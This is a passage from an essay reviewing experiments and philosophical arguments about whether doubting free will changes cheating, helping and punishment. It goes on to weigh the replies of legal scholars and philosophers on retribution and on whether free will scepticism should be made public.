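On average, reading or watching something against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations, which is a small change. If we picked one person who had seen such material and one who hadn't, the first would have the weaker belief about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the material had no effect. Belief in determinism rose by even less, 0.17 standard deviations.

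The drop in belief in free will also seems to wear off quickly. Belief was 0.38 standard deviations lower in experiments that measured it straight away, but only 0.21 lower in those that gave people another task first. Belief fell most when people read both a text and a set of statements, or had to summarise the argument immediately.

These people may not have come to doubt free will in the sense that matters to sceptics. The questionnaires measure agreement with claims such as "People have complete free will". Someone could reject that claim and still firmly believe that murderers deserve to suffer. The texts also made people slightly more inclined to believe in fate, and less inclined to believe in souls. Sceptics don't think fate controls our lives, and a reader who concludes that trying is pointless has misunderstood them. It would be unfair to blame Pereboom's arguments if such a reader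 then cheated.

The table gives the average effects on behaviour and attitudes, in standard deviations. A positive number means more of the behaviour or attitude among people who had read arguments against free will. Many of the experiments on cheating also count as experiments on antisocial behaviour.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | Range of uncertainty | After correcting for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
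| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

Without the last column, the average for antisocial behaviour would look respectable. But small experiments tended to report large effects and large experiments almost none, as we would expect if psychologists mostly published the experiments that worked. With only 30 people, a difference has to be very big to count as significant, so the small studies that reach a journal are the ones that happened to find a big difference. Genschow and colleagues therefore used the relationship between effect size and precision to estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would find. Their estimate was zero for all four outcomes.

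Such corrections are rough, particularly when they rest on only six or eight experiments, and Genschow and colleagues say they have not shown that doubting free will has no effect. They note that attempts to change people's behaviour typically affect what people do about half as much as what they intend to do. If something similar applies here, a text that lowers belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations might change behaviour by about 0.15. An experiment would need roughly 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and even Nadelhoffer and colleagues' largest had fewer than 1,000.

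A related result about self-control also failed to replicate. Davide Rigoni and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who had read Crick's text slowed down less than usual after making a mistake in a simple task, as though they cared less about getting it right. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* describes an attempt to repeat the study. The text lowered belief in free will about as much as before, but people slowed down after mistakes as they normally would.

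One experiment suggests that reading an argument against free will makes people kinder. In *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*, Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues (2017) had 40 people, in pairs, take turns choosing whether to give each other painful electric shocks. Each person had 60 chances and earned five cents per shock. Those who had read Crick's attack on free will gave about 31 shocks on average, while those who had read his passage on consciousness gave about 41. The researchers had expected the first group to give more.

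Sceptics should trust this result no more than the early results on cheating, even if they like it. The difference appeared only among the 20 women, and nobody had predicted that. People also tended to give about as many shocks as they had just received, so one ruthless or gentle person could affect two people's figures. Forty people are too few to show that doubting free will makes people kind, just as 30 students were too few to show that it makes them dishonest.

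### Do people punish less when they doubt free will?

Azim Shariff and colleagues reported in 2014 that arguments against free will make people more lenient. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* (Blakey, 2017) describes one of their experiments, in which people recommended a prison sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. Those who had first read a short brain-based explanation of behaviour that explicitly rejected free will recommended sentences about half as long as the others did. In another study, students recommended shorter sentences after a term of introductory neuroscience than before it, while a term of geography had no such effect.

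According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in this research who doubted free will were less inclined to punish for retribution but just as willing to use punishment for its good effects. This is what Pereboom and Caruso would hope for. If these people had become indifferent to crime, they would have been less willing to punish for either reason.

But Andrew Monroe and colleagues found nothing similar in a later series of experiments. They challenged free will in several ways, such as describing genetic and environmental causes of behaviour, or a supercomputer that could predict everything anyone would do. Participants judged offences ranging from sunbathing naked to selling drugs. They came to doubt that people in general have free will, but they blamed and punished the particular offender as much as before. They seem to have still thought that this offender had acted freely.

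Genschow and colleagues combined nine experiments on punishment. On average, participants were slightly more lenient when their belief in free will had been weakened, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Genschow and colleagues also mention a 2020 study in which professional judges believed less in free will after reading texts against it, but made the same judgements.

Judges do seem to respond when the explanation concerns the person they are sentencing. Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery (2012) asked American judges to sentence an imaginary psychopath for a violent assault. Some of the judges also read expert evidence about the biological causes of psychopathy. Those judges gave him just under 13 years on average, about a year less than the others did. The evidence could have led them to give a longer sentence, since a man whose brain makes him violent may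 look more dangerous as well as less to blame. Blakey reports that neuroscientific evidence also tended to favour the offender in an analysis of 800 real cases.

Blakey found a similar pattern among 728 people at the National Theatre in London, who answered questions about a violent offender either before or after seeing *Brainstorm*, a play about how the teenage brain develops. Those who had seen the play held a young offender less responsible for what he had done than those who had not yet seen it. They also thought he was less likely to reoffend than an adult offender. The play made no such difference to how responsible people thought the adult was, although adults' behaviour also depends on their brains.

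These results fit Strawson's account of exemptions better than they fit scepticism. The judges and the theatregoers had learned something that might set an offender apart from a normal adult, such as a disorder or a brain that was still developing. People in Monroe's experiments had learned something that, if true, applied to everyone, and it didn't occur to most of them to excuse anyone because of it. A sceptic will say they failed to see what followed from what they had read. They may have, but their responses suggest that telling a jury that every action has causes would help a defendant less than telling the jury about his childhood.

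### What surveys can and can't tell us

Evidence also comes from surveys. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, surveyed 8,917 people about small wrongs. People rated on a seven-point scale how much the person in each of ten stories deserved punishment. In one story, someone hiring a car keeps extra change he was given by mistake. In another, a driver dents a parked car and drives off without leaving a note.

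People who believed more strongly in free will gave slightly higher ratings. Within a country, a one-standard-deviation increase in belief was associated with a rating 0.11 points higher on the seven-point scale, after adjusting for age, sex, religion and politics. The importance people placed on religion predicted their ratings better than their belief in free will did.

The question is also about whether the person is "deserving" of punishment, which is close to what the two sides disagree about. A consistent sceptic would give a low rating even if he thought the driver ought to pay a fine. So the link may partly reflect people's views on desert rather than how severely they would treat anyone.

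Walton and colleagues also compared countries' average belief in free will with their average support for the death penalty, and found no significant link. This is weak evidence, because they list death penalty figures for only 38 countries and the estimate is imprecise: one extra point of average belief could go with anything from 0.8 points less support to about 2 points more, on a ten-point scale. An earlier survey of individuals in many countries found that people who believed in free will were more likely to favour the death penalty, though it measured their belief with only two questions.

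Even a strong correlation would not show what would happen if people changed their minds about free will. Suppose strict parents tend to teach their children both that everyone can always choose to behave and that bad behaviour must have consequences. Their children might grow up to believe in free will and favour harsh punishment without either belief having caused the other. Persuading them as adults that nobody has free will might then leave their views on punishment unchanged.

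The influence could also run the other way. If we want to punish someone, it is convenient to think he could have acted differently. Cory Clark and colleagues argued in 2014 that the wish to punish strengthens people's belief in free will. In one of their studies, students who had heard that somebody in their class had apparently cheated in an exam expressed a stronger belief in free will than students who had not. In another, people who had read about immoral behaviour had a lower opinion of scientific research that cast doubt on free will.

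If Clark and colleagues are right, we believe people acted freely partly because we want to punish them. That would be awkward for defenders of desert, who like to think that we punish people because they acted freely. It would also be awkward for sceptics, who could win the argument about free will and find that people were as eager to punish as ever and had found another justification.

The finding is in doubt, however. When Monroe and Dominic Ysidron tried to repeat some of these experiments in 2021, reading about immoral acts did not consistently strengthen people's general belief in free will. People did attribute more freedom to someone who had behaved badly, but also to someone who had behaved unusually well or oddly.

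Surveys have also complicated the claim that believing in free will makes people helpful. In five studies, Genschow asked 1,467 people about helping and about three beliefs: free will, determinism and *dualism*, the belief that people have a soul or mind that is more than their brain. The table shows how closely each belief was linked to helping, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

| Study | People | Free will | Dualism | Determinism |
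|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 359 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 253 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 251 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 249 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Dualism predicted helping better than free will did in every study, and in the first study belief in free will did not predict helping once Genschow had taken the other beliefs into account. Perhaps the people who offered Katie Banks more of their time were simply more religious. But in the fourth study none of the beliefs predicted helping well, and in the fifth the most helpful people were those who believed most strongly in determinism. In the last three studies, people who agreed with the statements about free will also tended to agree with those about souls and determinism, and some of them may have been agreeing with whatever they read.

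FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists Genschow's work as a successful replication of Baumeister's. Genschow's work replicated only the finding that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to be more helpful. The catalogue lists no attempt to replicate the experiments in which Baumeister and colleagues tried to change people's belief in free will.

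### The people nobody has followed

Nearly all of these experiments tested people within an hour or so after they read a page or two. Sceptics such as Pereboom and Caruso have held their view for decades and have had time to work out its implications. Nobody seems to have followed people like them for years to see whether they become more honest, more forgiving or more selfish. Genschow and colleagues note that even the effect of hearing the case against free will repeatedly, as people might in ordinary life, remains untested.

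Shariff and colleagues' students, who had a term of neuroscience, come closest. But they had presumably chosen the course, and it taught them about the brain rather than about what people deserve. Comparing convinced sceptics with everybody else would not help much, because people who already dislike punishment may find scepticism easier to accept. A better study might assign places on a popular free will course by lottery and, a year or two later, compare those who got in with those who didn't. The course would also have to explain that sceptics still expect people to respond to reasons and answer for what they do, which Crick's readers never learned.

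Even this would not settle whether Smilansky's fears or Caruso's hopes are justified, because both are about what would happen if most people doubted free will and their laws and habits changed to match. No experiment on individuals can reproduce that. A student who comes to doubt free will still lives among people who will blame her if she cheats, and under laws that will punish her if she steals, so she has the same reasons to behave as she had before.

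## Must we deny free will to give up retribution, and should the denial be made public?

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen think that most people will one day doubt free will and that the law will change to match. Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Officially, the law asks only whether a defendant was rational when he acted. Finding causes in his brain does not show that he wasn't.
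2. But people support retributive punishment because they feel that the crime came from *him*, and not from his genes, his upbringing or his brain.
3. There is no "him" apart from such things, and neuroscience will make this obvious.
4. So people will stop feeling that criminals deserve to suffer, and the law, which depends on the public's sense of justice, will follow.

As evidence for the second step, they quote an expert on violence and the brain who compared a person's will to a composer and the brain to an orchestra. If the symphony sounds bad, either may be at fault. The analogy makes the person something separate from his brain, though it seems sensible until we notice this.

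Greene and Cohen also imagine a murderer called Mr Puppet. At his trial, a scientist testifies that he designed Mr Puppet by selecting every gene, picking a mother who would let the baby cry for hours, and telling the boy's teachers and friends what to say to him. The plan worked, as it does for 95% of the people the scientist designs. Mr Puppet is sane and killed on purpose, so the law holds him fully responsible. Greene and Cohen expect us to find this unfair. They argue that it can't matter whether a scientist or chance arranged his genes and upbringing, and conclude that we are no freer than he is.

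### Replies from two lawyers

This is close to Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum. The legal scholar Stephen Morse takes the hard line. In *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology*, Morse (2008) imagines a second Mr Puppet with the same character, whom nobody designed. He agrees that no difference between the two men matters and that many people would excuse the first. But he thinks those people make what he calls the "fundamental psycholegal error" of treating the mere fact that an action had causes as an excuse for it. In his view, both men are responsible because both could understand and follow the law.

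Morse is right about what the law says. When the United States Supreme Court considered the insanity defence at length in *Clark v. Arizona* (2006), the phrase "free will" appeared only once, in a quotation from a group of psychiatrists. But Greene and Cohen accept this. They are predicting what people will feel once they can see the causes of crime, and people may abandon a law even if its official doctrine is consistent. Morse also doesn't show that it is an "error" to think causes excuse people. He says that if they did, nobody could ever be responsible, but sceptics accept that conclusion.

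Morse has a better reply to Greene and Cohen's forecast about brain scanners. They imagine you watching a film of your own brain as you choose salad over soup, with the neurons for each option shown in a different colour. They call the brain a "transparent bottleneck" because everything that influences you, from your genes to your grandmother's advice, has to act through it. Morse answers that such a film would not show that your reasons had no effect on your choice. In a real study, activity in certain parts of the brain helped to predict whether shoppers would buy something, even after the researchers had allowed for what the shoppers said. A newspaper reported this as though the brain had decided by itself what to buy. Morse points out that people weigh prices, and that finding the brain regions they use to do so does not show that the weighing made no difference. He admits that responsibility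 would be impossible if intentions never caused actions, but he thinks there is little evidence that they never do.

In *Responsible Choices, Desert-Based Legal Institutions, and the Challenges of Contemporary Neuroscience* (2011), the philosopher of law Michael Moore complains that neuroscientists conflate four worries: that we are merely machines, that brain states beyond our control cause our choices, that our choices do not cause our actions, and that we can be wrong about our own minds. The third would be devastating if true. Greene and Cohen rely mainly on the second, which a compatibilist can easily accept.

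Moore, a retributivist, developed these replies in *Mechanical Choices* (2020). In her review of the book, *Michael S. Moore*, Sofia Jeppsson reports his complaint that Greene and Cohen mix their point about free will with others about dualism and a little man inside the brain, as though all were part of the same "something fishy" in our ordinary ideas of action. She thinks he shows that retributive justice does not depend on anything science has disproved, but adds that this doesn't show retributive justice to be morally justified.

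### Has the law changed?

So far the forecast has not come true, at least in the United States. Caruso (2020) reports in *Justice without Retribution* that the American Law Institute has revised its Model Penal Code to make desert the dominant principle of sentencing, the opposite of what Greene and Cohen expected. Lawyers do use neuroscience, but usually to ask for a lighter sentence, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. A lawyer who says that a tumour made her client violent is not suggesting that other violent people deserve no punishment.

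Greene and Cohen gave no date for the change in attitudes they predicted, and nobody yet has the scanners they imagined. But experiments have not yet shown that change. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports that most people who read about a scanner that could predict every decision still thought free will was possible. In Andrew Monroe's experiments, people who came to doubt free will blamed offenders as much as before.

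In *Will Retributivism Die and Will Neuroscience Kill It?*, Fileva and Tresan (2015) expect retribution to decline for a different reason. They think people tolerate terrible prisons because they don't yet care about prisoners, but will eventually feel compassion for them. They say biologists' discoveries about race did not cause the decline in racism. The popularity of long sentences counts against their forecast as much as against Greene and Cohen's. But Fileva and Tresan believe in free will, so they show that a person can want to abolish retribution without denying free will.

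### Responsible, but not deserving to suffer

Free will is not enough to justify retribution. Even if the drunk driver had enough control to deserve blame, a retributivist must also show that he deserves to suffer and that the state should make sure he does. T. M. Scanlon, who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism, accepts blame but denies that a wrongdoer's suffering is ever good in itself. In his view, to blame someone is to change your relationship with him because of what his action shows about him. The cyclist, for example, might stop trusting the driver or refuse to be his friend.

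Scanlon also has another defence of penalties, which he illustrates in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A city has to move some hazardous waste, so it fences off the site and warns everyone to stay away. One person hears the warning, goes to look out of curiosity and breathes in the dust. She can't complain that the city wronged her, because it gave her a good chance to avoid the danger, but nobody thinks she deserved to fall ill. Similarly, a drunk driver may have no complaint about losing his licence after two warnings, even if he doesn't deserve to suffer. This is much like H. L. A. Hart's argument about fair warning, and a sceptic about free will could accept most of it.

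Erin Kelly gives more practical reasons for giving up retribution. In *The Limits of Blame* (2018), she argues that a criminal trial shows that someone broke the law in a certain state of mind, but not how hard it would have been for him to do better. Two men convicted of the same robbery may differ greatly in mental health, education and the dangers they grew up with, so their convictions are a poor measure of how much moral blame they deserve. She would punish people to prevent harm, within limits set by fairness. Her argument requires only that courts are bad at finding out how much people are to blame, so she does not have to claim that nobody ever is.

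A philosopher can also revise the idea of free will and keep retribution. Shaun Nichols, according to a review of his book *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, rejects important parts of the ordinary idea of free will but thinks retributive attitudes can remain legitimate.

Whole countries may also treat responsibility and punishment as separate questions. Bruce Waller thinks Sweden and Finland punish less harshly partly because they have moved away from the idea of moral responsibility. Lake, in a symposium on Waller's *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility*, suggests that Swedes and Finns hold people fully responsible but are less committed to punishing them. The survey that found no significant link between a country's average belief in free will and its support for the death penalty fits Lake's suggestion slightly better, but it is weak evidence.

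The behavioural geneticist Kathryn Paige Harden also wants to keep responsibility and give up retribution. Her book *Original Sin* (2026) opens with her boyfriend taking LSD in the Texas desert and becoming convinced that he has crashed his car and killed her. She writes that he was horrified because he believed he could do nothing about it and would still be responsible. She asks whether people whose genes make them more likely to commit crimes are in a similar position.

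Damien Morris (2026), in *Paige Harden's Original Sin and Free Will*, accuses Harden of avoiding what he calls the "determinist's dilemma". If all behaviour has natural causes, then either moral responsibility is compatible with this or nobody is morally responsible. In an earlier book, he says, Harden held people responsible only for what *known* genetic and environmental causes could not explain. On that view, a burglar would become less responsible whenever researchers explained more of the causes of burglary. He thinks her new book makes a different mistake by holding people responsible without free will, and that this brings back the theology she rejects.

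Damien Morris is right that Harden has to choose, but "responsibility" has several senses, and she could choose differently for each. A burglar may owe his victim an explanation and the price of a new window without deserving to suffer. If Harden wants to keep only this kind of responsibility, her view is close to Pereboom's and is not theological. Morris's criticism is fair if she thinks people deserve condemnation for a nature they did not choose.

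### Is Dennett's desert really desert?

Daniel Dennett and Gregg Caruso debated free will in the book *Just Deserts* (2021). In Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021), an interviewer asked them whether the men who started and sustained the Lebanese civil war were morally responsible for the destruction. Dennett said they were, but Caruso denied that they were responsible in the sense that involves basic desert, because luck helps shape who people are and what they do.

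The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Philosophy Now's *Just Deserts*, a review of their book, reports that Dennett also rejects retributive justice and thinks American prisons train people to be criminals. He still says that wrongdoers deserve punishment, in the way that a footballer who commits a foul deserves a penalty. He thinks a society, like a game, works better with rules that people respect, and that those who knowingly break them deserve the consequences. This resembles Manuel Vargas's defence of blame.

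Caruso replies that this is not basic desert, because it depends on the benefits of having the rules. He calls Dennett "more of a free will sceptic than he admits" in remarks quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Gregg Caruso on free will, the justice system, prisons* (2020). Dennett thinks basic desert is a phantom that nobody needs. Moore criticises Dennett from the opposite side, calling part of his view "cheap compatibilism".

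Caruso seems right about the word "desert", since a retributivist who learned that the drunk driver deserved his sentence only in the way a footballer deserves a penalty would feel that Dennett had changed the subject. But the disagreement also affects who should be punished. If the driver is already sorry and punishing him would do no good, Dennett can say that the rules still apply, whereas Caruso would see no reason to punish him. Dennett then has to show that a system that refers to desert works better than one that refers only to rules, protection and repair, but neither he nor Caruso has much evidence about this.

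Dennett and Caruso also disagree about luck. Dennett thinks it tends to even out over a lifetime, so most adults have had a fair chance to become responsible people. Caruso replies that bad luck often leads to more bad luck, as when a child with violent parents does badly at school and then can't find work. Caruso's account better describes many prisoners' lives, although it doesn't show that nobody has had a fair chance.

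### How sure do we have to be?

Caruso has an argument that does not require anyone to deny free will. In outline:

1. Anyone who seriously harms people on purpose needs a justification that meets a high standard of proof.
2. Retributivists justify the harm of punishment by saying that wrongdoers deserve it, in the basic sense.
3. Nobody has shown to a high standard that people ever have the free will this requires.
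4. So, unless there is some stronger reason on the other side, retributive punishment is seriously wrong.

He borrows the standard from criminal trials, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt because so much is at stake for the defendant. Suppose a juror is 95% sure that a man committed a murder, and 70% sure that murderers ever deserve to suffer. If the two claims are independent, she should be only about 67% sure that this man deserves to suffer (0.95 × 0.7). No court would convict him if it were only 67% sure that he was the killer.

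The argument is strongest against libertarians. Robert Kane's theory is true only if a person's brain becomes chaotic when she is torn between two choices, is sensitive to quantum events, and amplifies them enough to affect her decision. Kane does not claim that anyone has shown all this, and it is a lot to assume before imprisoning someone for life. Richard Double calls libertarians "hard-hearted" if they hold people responsible while admitting how little evidence they have that people make the kind of choice they think responsibility requires.

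The compatibilist view does not depend on undiscovered facts about the brain. Compatibilists can say that the dispute is about morality, and that courts don't require proof of moral principles. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant took the money, but not that stealing is wrong. But hardly anyone doubts that stealing is wrong. If many thoughtful people had good arguments that it was harmless and fair, we would hesitate to imprison thieves.

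Morse, a compatibilist, puts the burden of proof on anyone who rejects common sense. Caruso quotes him as saying he will continue to believe in robust responsibility until he meets "an incontrovertible argument that all would accept". Philosophy hardly ever provides such an argument, so this standard would hardly ever require him to change his mind. Caruso thinks common sense may deserve the benefit of the doubt about whether the external world exists, because we don't punish anyone on the basis of the answer. He says we should be more cautious when the answer decides whether we hurt people, as governments are about pollution that may be dangerous.

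Retributivists could answer that caution also counts against giving up retribution, because letting murderers off is an injustice if they do deserve to suffer. But courts already treat punishing an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one, and it is hard to see why doubts about desert should be different. Caruso has to meet the same standard of justification himself, because quarantine takes away people's freedom. He relies on the right of self-defence, which is much less controversial than basic desert, but it is far from certain how much preventive detention that right can justify.

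This seems to me the best argument against retribution, because it assumes so little. But Caruso aims it only at people who think desert is enough to justify punishment, so negative retributivists, who also believe in desert, can accept it.

### The case for silence

Saul Smilansky denies libertarian free will but thinks most people are better off believing in it. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), he says nobody needs to deceive them, because they have the illusion already. He fears that if they lost it, they might see the guilty and the innocent as equally undeserving and be less horrified when courts punished the innocent. He also fears that someone tempted to do wrong could expect to excuse himself afterwards. According to Lake, Smilansky also thinks sceptics are too optimistic about life without moral responsibility.

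Ken Levy (not the Neil Levy who argues from luck) believes in free will, but in *Let's Not Do Responsibility Skepticism* he argues that the law should stay retributive even if sceptics are right. He says that sceptics would have to excuse everyone. We excuse people who are insane because they are not responsible, and if nobody is responsible, it would be unfair to excuse only some of us. He also thinks that once courts stopped caring about blame, nothing would stop the state from detaining people for having criminal friends, poor self-control or an unsuccessful career, since these all help predict crime. Prosecutors might also no longer have to prove intention, so the law could treat a man who killed his wife deliberately the same as one who killed his wife through carelessness.

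The argument about excuses is weak. Sceptics would excuse everyone in the sense that no one would deserve to suffer, but they could still treat people differently. Someone with delusions may need a hospital, while a fine may be enough for someone who can respond to reasons. Knowing what someone intended also helps us predict what they may do next. Ken Levy rightly points out that a careless man who never learns may be more dangerous than a murderer who has reformed, but that is a reason to consider other things as well as intention.

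His fear that people will be detained for the risk they pose is more serious. Caruso's presumption of harmlessness would forbid this in almost every real case, but Ken Levy doubts that such principles would survive a public demand for safety. He may be right, but belief in desert did not prevent such detention in England and Wales. Courts there gave each prisoner sentenced to imprisonment for public protection (IPP) a tariff, or minimum term, based on the offence, and thousands were then held beyond it because they were considered a risk.

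Ken Levy also says that people would lose some of their dignity if we stopped thinking them responsible, because it would be unclear how they differed from sophisticated robots. In 2022 he wrote that no computer could write an article like his and revise it after criticism, and he took this ability as a sign of something richer than responding to reasons. Computers can now do this, so anyone who doesn't want to credit them with free will has to accept that the ability was never good evidence of it. People still differ from machines in other ways, for instance in what they can suffer, and free will sceptics don't deny any of these differences.

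Keeping the denial of free will from the public is hard to reconcile with honesty. A judge who privately agreed with Smilansky would have to tell a man that he deserved twenty years in prison while believing that he didn't, and so would deceive the very person the illusion harmed. If judges shared the illusion, they would be sincere, but they could not tell when it had stopped being useful.

It is also too late to keep the denial of free will secret, since Smilansky has published his argument and Sapolsky's book has been widely publicised. Ken Levy admits that the illusion would stop working if most people became sceptics, because they would lose trust in courts that relied on an idea they rejected. He thinks this is very unlikely, but if he is right, sceptics are also less likely to do harm by saying what they think.

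### Telling people

Thomas Nadelhoffer defends the opposite policy in *The Threat of Shrinking Agency and Free Will Disillusionism* (2011). He thinks that if ordinary beliefs about free will are mistaken and encourage hatred, revenge and a lack of empathy, philosophers and psychologists ought to help correct them. The large experiments he later led found that doubting free will did not make people cheat, which removes one reason for keeping quiet. They do not show that such doubt would make people kinder, and the evidence that it makes them less punitive is weak.

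Nadelhoffer's policy is more honest than Smilansky's, provided that sceptics explain their view well enough that nobody concludes that trying is pointless. But it is slow, because reading an argument against free will changes people's beliefs only a little, and the change seems to fade quickly. A campaign of articles and lectures is therefore unlikely to persuade a whole country.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner called free will a necessary fiction. Greene and Cohen suggest that we may need it only for some purposes, much as we can treat space as flat when finding our way round a supermarket but must account for its curvature when launching a spacecraft. We may be unable to stop resenting a rude neighbour and still be able to set desert aside when we write a criminal law or decide whether someone should be put to death.

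This is much less demanding than giving up resentment altogether. But it could produce the same distrust that Ken Levy describes, with the roles reversed, because voters who believe in desert would live under laws written by people who don't. Legislators can avoid some of this distrust by giving reasons that both groups accept. A minister could say that very long sentences prevent few crimes, that courts are bad at measuring blame, and that we are not sure enough about desert to hurt people for its sake. She could make this case without mentioning free will, and could still answer truthfully if a journalist asked whether she believed in it.
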